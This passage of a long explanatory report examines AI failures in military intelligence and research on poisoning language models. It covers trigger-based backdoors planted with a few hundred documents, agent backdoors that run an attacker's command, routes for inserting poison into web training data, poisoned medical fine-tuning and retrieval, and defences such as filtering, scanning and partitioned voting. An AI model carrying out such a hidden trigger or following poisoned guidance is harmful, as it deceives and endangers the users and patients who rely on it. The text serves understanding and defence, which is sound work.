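The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, as Schuler summarises them, require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. US officials told CNN that in practice different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions. No single set of rules sets out how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), one source told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. Another said that this kind of error had happened before in the intelligence community.

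The US military has deliberately adopted AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which is meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. It covers tools for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, and a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. In the memo announcing the strategy, the department promised to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models, at every level of classification. Hegseth said the department would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

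Officials defend this by warning that if the United States ever has to fight China, an enemy that had integrated AI better could choose targets and move forces before American commanders had decided what to do. Waiting for perfect safeguards would then also put soldiers and civilians at risk. Wide access also lets staff discover useful applications that a central office would not have thought of.

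That argument is reasonable where minutes matter, as in missile defence, but much weaker for a cargo ship. At 14 knots, a ship covers 28 nautical miles in two hours, so the military could usually have spent two hours checking the manifest and still intercepted it. There would have been less time if the ship was about to enter a port or another country's waters, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was.

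AI could give analysts more time to check reports, but only if they and their managers use the time saved that way. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. Defense One cites research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", a rather extreme form of automation bias. If this also occurs among trained analysts, requiring human approval of every report would achieve little unless the approver also had to open the sources.

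TechRadar reports that staff sent GenAI.mil tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false claim in a circulated report, there would be dozens of such reports.

In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship episode and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they accused the agencies of putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of governance. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security. Their letter attributes false outputs to "outdated input data or outright hallucination". These problems need different remedies, since even a perfectly maintained target database would not have prevented the false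 report about the ship.

The senators want professional standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency whose analysts use language models could meet that standard literally, just as none has ever eliminated human errors. A more achievable rule would require that, before a report goes out, a second person compare every claim that could trigger the use of force with its original source, in this case the manifest.

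## The 250-document poisoning experiment

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. The police commanders who reportedly talked victims out of filing complaints also distorted data on purpose, but they did it to improve their statistics, not to influence forecasting software. Large language models seem easy to poison because pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, uses enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

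Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 novels. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the largest models would be the best protected.

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, showed that this assumption fails for at least one kind of backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size tested.

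### Seventy-two models

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a model). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

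The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. The team chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random text. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

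The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The last column below shows how many poisoned documents each model would have needed to match the smallest model's share of poisoned data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents for an equal share |
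|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model was the least affected, even though they made up the largest share of its training data. If that share had determined the outcome, the largest model would have been affected much less than the smallest. A chart published by Anthropic shows the smallest model's perplexity rising by about 240 by the end of training, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, this difference mostly disappeared.

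The researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the number needed may vary between 100 and 250 depending on model size. That variation would be small compared with the 22-fold difference in the models' training text.

### Why more clean text did not help

In Guan and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, correct labels outweighed wrong ones because both were attached to the same kinds of image. But clean documents hardly ever contain a rare trigger phrase, so almost nothing in them contradicts the poisoned ones. If no honest driver in the customs example used a green tarpaulin, the bribed clerk's 200 invented reports would be the only evidence about green tarpaulins, whether the service had 100,000 other files or ten million. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset any remaining dilution.

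The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. They fitted this curve to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

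success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is best read as a summary of their data.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training method. When the team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, reaching 80% success took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on how strongly each example adjusted the model. The figure of 250 is only the number that worked for one simple backdoor under one set of conditions.

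### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that its users would notice. An intelligence service has more reason to fear a model that leaks a file or leaves a ship out of a report. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to leak data in a complex way. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

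Later experiments suggest that more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent with 4 billion parameters misuse its software tools when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But no run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

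The clean examples in those runs helped hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With too few clean examples, a model tends to misbehave all the time, and someone would soon notice.

The most worrying result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026), by a team that included Anthropic researchers. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters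 and 13.1% for one with 600 million.

That trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. When the researchers reduced the poison for the rare-string version to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and another with about 20 times as much poison gave a rate of 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Nobody has published a test of the stronger, ordinary-text trigger with so few documents.

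All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for harmful actions. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples and one with 7 billion needed 15.

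### Getting documents into the training set

Writing 250 documents is easy, but an attacker must also get them into a developer's dataset. Anthropic regards this as the main obstacle, and notes that anyone who could guarantee that a single poisoned web page would be included could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They simulated the process and did not post anything on real websites. About 3.4% of web pages in their sample had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters of an openly documented dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

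0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 study, so 250 of them might not be enough. Attackers can also buy expired web addresses that datasets still point to.

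A fine-tuning dataset is a smaller and more closely guarded target. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write such data, although researchers have studied this kind of attack much less. For a police force or an intelligence service that fine-tunes a model on its own files, a dishonest employee like the customs clerk may be a more realistic threat than a stranger on the web.

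### When the share does matter

Some kinds of poisoning do weaken as the dataset grows. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias toward something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, by fine-tuning them on answers that looked harmless. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

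General damage to a model also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their results roughly followed this rule:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and *ε* is the poisoned share. *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and training length. Adding clean text lowers *ε*, which reduces the damage.

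Clean data likely explains the difference. Clean examples shape a model's ordinary answers, so they compete with poisoned examples that would change its general attitude or quality. A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, and clean examples have little effect on how the model responds to those. If this is right, a larger dataset protects an agency against a gradual decline in quality but not against a hidden trigger.

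### Filtering the data

A filter can stop a poisoning attack without catching every poisoned document. If it removes 90% of them, an attacker who places 250 documents has 25 left, well below the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. The attacker would have to place 2,500 to end up with 250.

False positives are also less serious here than in policing or targeting, because discarding a harmless web page hurts nobody. If all documents in the largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, it would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that caught 225 poisoned documents and wrongly discarded 1% of the harmless ones would remove about 1.5 million harmless documents.

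Random gibberish is easy to spot, but poisoned text that reads like normal prose is harder to recognise. Graf and colleagues found that having another model rewrite the training text, which some developers already do, removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. False medical advice would look like normal prose too. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove user comments or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. This could work better than judging the text itself, because it relies on where the text came from.

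In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data, including a filter model that had been given an exact description of the attack, and none reliably stopped it. Checking examples one at a time also ignores how they interact. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but reliably create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered.

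### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the 2025 study, continued pretraining slowly eroded the language-switching backdoor. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, worked in much smaller numbers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of them cut the success rate to below 30%.

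Those corrective examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot write such examples, and general training may not remove it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

More drastic treatment works better but damages the model. *TARE* (2026) reports tests of two methods on a model with 7 billion parameters: heavy retraining, and retraining combined with pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Each method removed the backdoor in seven of eight runs. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 9 percentage points after retraining alone and about 15 after retraining with pruning. Most of this loss came from the treatment itself rather than from removing the backdoor, so treating a clean model as a precaution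 would lower its score by nearly as much.

### Searching the finished model

Ordinary tests of ability do not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining. Finding a backdoor requires looking for the trigger or for traces that the poison left in the model.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

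A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it never finds the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found inputs that did not activate the backdoor but disguised requests as role-play by an archaic character, which gives an investigator an initial clue about the trigger.

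Another approach is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested this on models whose fine-tuning data was 20% to 50% poisoned. In a realistic attack, the poisoned share could be tiny, and legitimate changes might then hide the backdoor. The comparison also cannot show whether a change was malicious.

Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data and recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. These checks don't require knowing the trigger, because a harmful command has to appear at some point. They are less useful for a model that writes reports, because the harmful output may be one plausible but false sentence.

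### The partition defence

Filters and scanners offer no guarantee that they have caught everything. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence that does guarantee something, and it works even if nobody ever finds the poison. For the customs service, it would go like this:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on a file's contents, assigns each of the 100,000 files to one of 50 groups.
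2. The developers train a separate model on each group of about 2,000 files.
3. When a van arrives, all 50 models vote on whether to search it, and the majority decides.

Suppose 38 models vote to search a van and 12 vote to let it through. A smuggler who adds one poisoned file can affect only the model whose group receives it. In the worst case that model changes sides, which makes the vote 37 to 13 and cuts the lead by two. After 12 poisoned files the vote is still 26 to 24 for a search. A thirteenth could produce a tie. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the general condition under which *k* changes cannot overturn a result:

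*V₁* − *V₂* ≥ 2*k* + 1

*V₁* is the number of votes for the winning answer and *V₂* is the number for the runner-up. Here the lead is 26 votes. That is enough for *k* = 12, which requires a lead of 25, but not for *k* = 13, which requires 27.

The hash function assigns each file to a group based only on that file's contents. If the developers instead assigned files in order, one extra file at the start could shift all the others into different groups and change every model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts altering an existing file as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another.

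The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. If only 100 of the 100,000 vans belong to smugglers, each of the 50 models sees about two of them, which is hardly enough to learn what smuggling looks like. The defence suits simple tasks with plenty of examples. On a standard set of handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* could guarantee that the answers for at least half of the test images would stay the same even if an attacker inserted or removed more than 500 training images.

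The drawbacks are far greater for large language models. Protecting against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 519 million, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the 2025 study. The models would write much worse, and the developer would have to run all 501 for every answer.

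Voting is also harder with free text, because models can express the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote. They can vote on one token at a time instead, but then no model can continue until each vote is counted, and a single changed token can alter everything after it. When Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models in this way, the basic method could guarantee, on average, only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example and less than one token against nine.

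The defence is more practical for fine-tuning, when the model only has to choose from a short list. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small language model to pick the right software tool for a request, dividing 50,000 examples among them. For the typical request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system pick a wrong tool. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, and restoring the original speed would require running the copies in parallel on many processors. The guarantee also covered only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor from pretraining would be present in all 500 copies.

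Voting can help even when the guarantee no longer applies. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data, enough to reach all 20 of their models. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%.

The guarantee is only that a limited number of changes would not have altered the answer, which may still be wrong. If the customs camera reads every B as an 8, the false trips end up in all 50 groups, and all 50 models may vote to search the baker's van.

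## Medical misinformation in a training set

False medical text can do harm without a trigger, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document experiment, because people already ask about vaccines and drug doses. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with invented medical articles. Their models gave more harmful answers even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were false, and standard medical tests did not reveal the damage.

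### Which topics rest on unchecked sources

The team picked 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to them, in about 4.5% of its documents.

The researchers then sorted The Pile's 22 parts by how easily an outsider could plant false text in them. Alber and colleagues' supplement lists 15 as "stable", including two collections of medical papers from the US database PubMed, and seven as "vulnerable", including ordinary web pages, YouTube subtitles and the programmers' site GitHub. Most mentions of the medical topics were in the PubMed collections. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts came from sources that nobody moderates.

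That figure estimates how much of the medical text an attacker could reach, and is a poor guide to how much of it is true. Books published before 1919 count as stable because nobody can corrupt them now, although their medical advice may be badly out of date. Wikipedia also counts as stable because its editors monitor it, but the researchers concede that vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice.

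### Training the models and judging their answers

GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles in the style of research papers that contradict accepted practice. The team generated 5,000 articles for each targeted topic and left other topics alone for comparison. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on clean data and six on poisoned data. False articles about one of the three medical fields made up 0.5% or 1% of each poisoned model's training tokens. To test smaller shares, the researchers trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. They poisoned only models they trained themselves, although an article from their hospital, NYU Langone, gives the impression that they poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

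They also put the false text directly into the training data. A real attacker would first need web crawlers to collect the text and quality filters to keep it, and Graf and colleagues' estimates for comment sections suggest that most attempts would fail at this stage.

To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Clinicians read hundreds of the resulting passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient.

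| Poisoned share | Model size (parameters) | False tokens | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 1.3 billion | 314 million and 157 million | More harmful answers, even on medical topics the articles did not target |
| 0.1% | 4 billion | 105 million | Later training on sound medical answers did not significantly reduce the harm |
| 0.001% | 4 billion | 1 million | Over 7% of answers contained misinformation |

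With 0.001% of the training data poisoned, the lowest share at which the team found a significant effect, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to Artsi and colleagues. This almost certainly means percentage points, because a few hundred passages are too few to detect a rise from, say, 6.9% to 7.2%. The clean model's rate would then have been between 2% and 3%, and the poisoned data would have more than doubled it.

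One million tokens is about 1,700 of the false articles, which would cost less than $4 at the price the researchers paid. They calculate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They did not test this. The calculation assumes that the attack's effect depends on the share of training text that is false, whereas the effect of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. This assumption is reasonable for false claims that compete with accurate ones.

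The study measured harmful answers, not injuries to patients. Its models could only continue a piece of text and had not been trained to follow instructions as chatbots are. A bad answer would harm a patient only if someone believed it and acted on it. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not improve their diagnoses, although the model alone was right 90% of the time. The physicians evidently did not just copy its answers, which made them less accurate than they could have been but would offer some protection if the model were poisoned. A patient who asks a chatbot at home does not have this protection.

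### Why the benchmarks missed it

The team tested the models on five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. The best known, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions from professional medical exams. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five benchmarks.

Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. If 13 of those questions concern vaccines and a poisoned model gets an extra 5% of them wrong, it would lose less than one question, and its overall score would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. The exam is also multiple choice, while the clinicians judged free text, where a model can add false claims of its own. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

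Even asking a model directly about a suspected falsehood can miss the damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then asked yes-or-no questions about each capital and used the answers to pick one of eight cities. In one small model, the correct capital still ranked higher in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. On a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, a larger model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points below one trained on true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Capitals are much simpler than medicine, but there is no obvious reason medical facts would be easier to test.

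### Poisoned fine-tuning

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned models that had already been trained. They fine-tuned the models on summaries of 1,000 hospital notes, each paired with either sound or harmful advice. The harmful advice discouraged Covid-19 vaccination, ordered unnecessary scans, or prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 200 other patients.

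| GPT-4o's advice | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Yang and colleagues call the effect on three medical benchmarks negligible. This slightly understates the effect, since one score fell by 6.5 percentage points, though others rose by up to 2.7. A hospital without a clean copy of the model for comparison would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

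This attack requires far more poisoned data than Alber's. Harmful advice became more common in the model's output as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. The likely attacker is therefore someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process and then offers the finished model to hospitals.

Unusual advice alone would not prove tampering, because models differed even before any fine-tuning: GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient, while one version of Llama 2 recommended it to only 8%. Rephrasing the question and checking whether the advice changes reduced the attack's success by an average of 43% for GPT-4o, but by only 17% for Llama 3.3. The reduction was much smaller for either model when the attacker had trained it on rephrased questions.

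An attacker may not need false training data to put misinformation into a medical model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by directly changing about 1% of a model's parameters, which an audit of its training data would not detect.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues first tried to repair their poisoned models. They instructed one to follow the best evidence, gave it summaries of PubMed papers, and trained another on 16,407 medical questions with sound answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harm. But the models had not learned to follow instructions or use documents, and the search for papers found only nine different summaries, so the methods might work better on a modern chatbot.

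The team then proposed checking each answer against a knowledge graph, a structured store of accepted relations such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". Theirs contained 416,302 relations between 21,706 medical concepts, which software had compiled from PubMed. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and puts each into the same three-part form.
2. A smaller model matches the terms to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma".
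3. A program looks for the claimed relation in the graph and flags the claim if it is missing. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it does the reverse.

When scored on whole passages, the check flagged 91.9% of the harmful ones (its recall), and 80.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). Out of 100 harmful passages, it would catch about 92 and miss about 8. It would also wrongly flag about 23 harmless passages.

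The check wrongly flagged 23 harmless passages, more than half of those in the test (56% before rounding). Its reported accuracy was 78.1%, so the 8 misses and 23 false alarms made up the remaining 21.9% of passages. There must therefore have been about 140 passages in total, about 40 of them harmless.

In a hospital, most answers would be harmless. If 7% of 1,000 answers were harmful, as in the model with 0.001% poison, and the check performed as it did in the test, the result would be:

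| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 521 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 409 | 415 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About 89% of the flags would be wrong, for the same reason that a search for rare militants produces many false positives. Staff would have to review more than half of all answers and would probably soon start to dismiss the warnings.

The lookup correctly classified 99.4% of a test set that mixed relations from the graph with scrambled versions. Its accuracy was 72.4% on claims that GPT-4 had extracted from ordinary text. Most of the errors in the second test must therefore come from extracting and matching the claims, or from true claims missing from the graph.

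A three-part relation also contains no information about the patient. Some of Yang and colleagues' poisoned models recommended ibuprofen to people with kidney disease, for whom it can be dangerous. Checking this advice against a graph that records only that ibuprofen treats pain would not catch the error. The check also cannot flag a missing warning, because there is no claim to look up.

### When the accepted record is wrong

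Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Doctors now know that a bacterium causes many ulcers and that antibiotics can cure those. A graph compiled in 1980 would have flagged advice to treat ulcers with antibiotics as misinformation and accepted the old explanation. A graph that nobody updates has the same weakness as the target database that still listed the Minab school as part of a naval base.

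Frequent updates would only partly solve the problem. TechSpot points out that PubMed still contains papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned. A relation without a date gives no sign of its age. New findings also take time to reach a graph, so the check would be least reliable when medical knowledge is changing fast, as in the first months of an epidemic. Hospitals that used the same graph would all make the same mistakes.

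False claims can also enter the scientific record. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked). The preprints included thanks to a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up. By April, chatbots from Microsoft and Google were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the preprints. A knowledge graph that software compiled from papers like theirs could include bixonimania as an accepted disease.

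Four documents were enough here, probably because no accurate text about bixonimania contradicted them. The chatbots repeated the claim within months, which is fast for a new round of training, so some chatbots may well have found the documents through a web search.

### Clinical systems that retrieve documents

Many medical AI systems search for guidelines or papers before they answer. This makes them less dependent on what the model learned in training and gives doctors a source to check, but a false document can affect an answer as soon as the system finds it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for such systems, malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

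In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a corrupted guideline. They wrote 500 hospital cases and gave 21 models two versions of the relevant guideline for each, one genuine and one with a single harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did worst when the change was a missing drug warning, choosing the altered version in 61.7% of those cases. They did best when the altered version was labelled as outdated, choosing it in only 11.9% of cases, though a label is much easier to spot than outdated advice without one.

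The order of the two versions mattered more than which model was choosing. Models picked the first version 73% of the time, so they were right in 82.3% of cases when the genuine guideline came first and in 36.7% when it came second. In a real system, a search engine's ranking could have the same effect. Models that reason before answering were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others.

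In the test, every model had to choose without looking anything up or asking a doctor, which probably made the results worse than they would be in a well-designed system. But the test always included the genuine guideline, whereas a real search might return only the corrupted one.

Models tend to treat a document they are given as true, even when its claims are implausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with things such as heroin, mustard gas or a SIM card. Nine models mostly accepted the results and gave confident answers. One answer suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even when the researchers told the models to be sceptical, none was much more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacement than about the real treatment. The models' answers expressed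 more doubt when the trial reports were not provided.

Mo and colleagues point out that people usually want a model to follow the documents it receives. A sound guideline might even correct a model whose training data was poisoned. But the same deference makes a corrupted guideline dangerous. Both studies appeared by February 2026, and today's models may be better at spotting a bad document.

The style of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a January 2026 study of 20 models, which accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual and 46% of the time when the same claims appeared in formal clinical language, such as a hospital discharge note. Alber and colleagues' false articles were written like research papers, so they would have had the same advantage.

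Misleading medical text can reach patients without an attack. In November 2026, Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* reported on researchers who asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics. All three conditions are linked to stem cell treatment, so clinics that sell it have a commercial reason to publish such material.

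## The Pravda network and propaganda in chatbot sources

Pravda is a network of pro-Russian news websites that publishes millions of articles a year and has very few human readers. Some researchers believe its intended audience is AI models. Chatbots have repeated claims from its pages, but researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone planned it.

### Millions of articles, few readers

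In early 2025 the network had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish stories from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce none of their own. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Its researchers write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that this estimate is probably too low, because their sample left out some of the most active sites.

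Chine Labbé of NewsGuard later put the network at 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. The German edition has since slowed down. It published over 800,000 articles in three years, or roughly 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to figures from the German broadcaster NDR cited in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

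Very few people read these sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The sites have no search function, many pages scroll badly, and the translations contain obvious mistakes.

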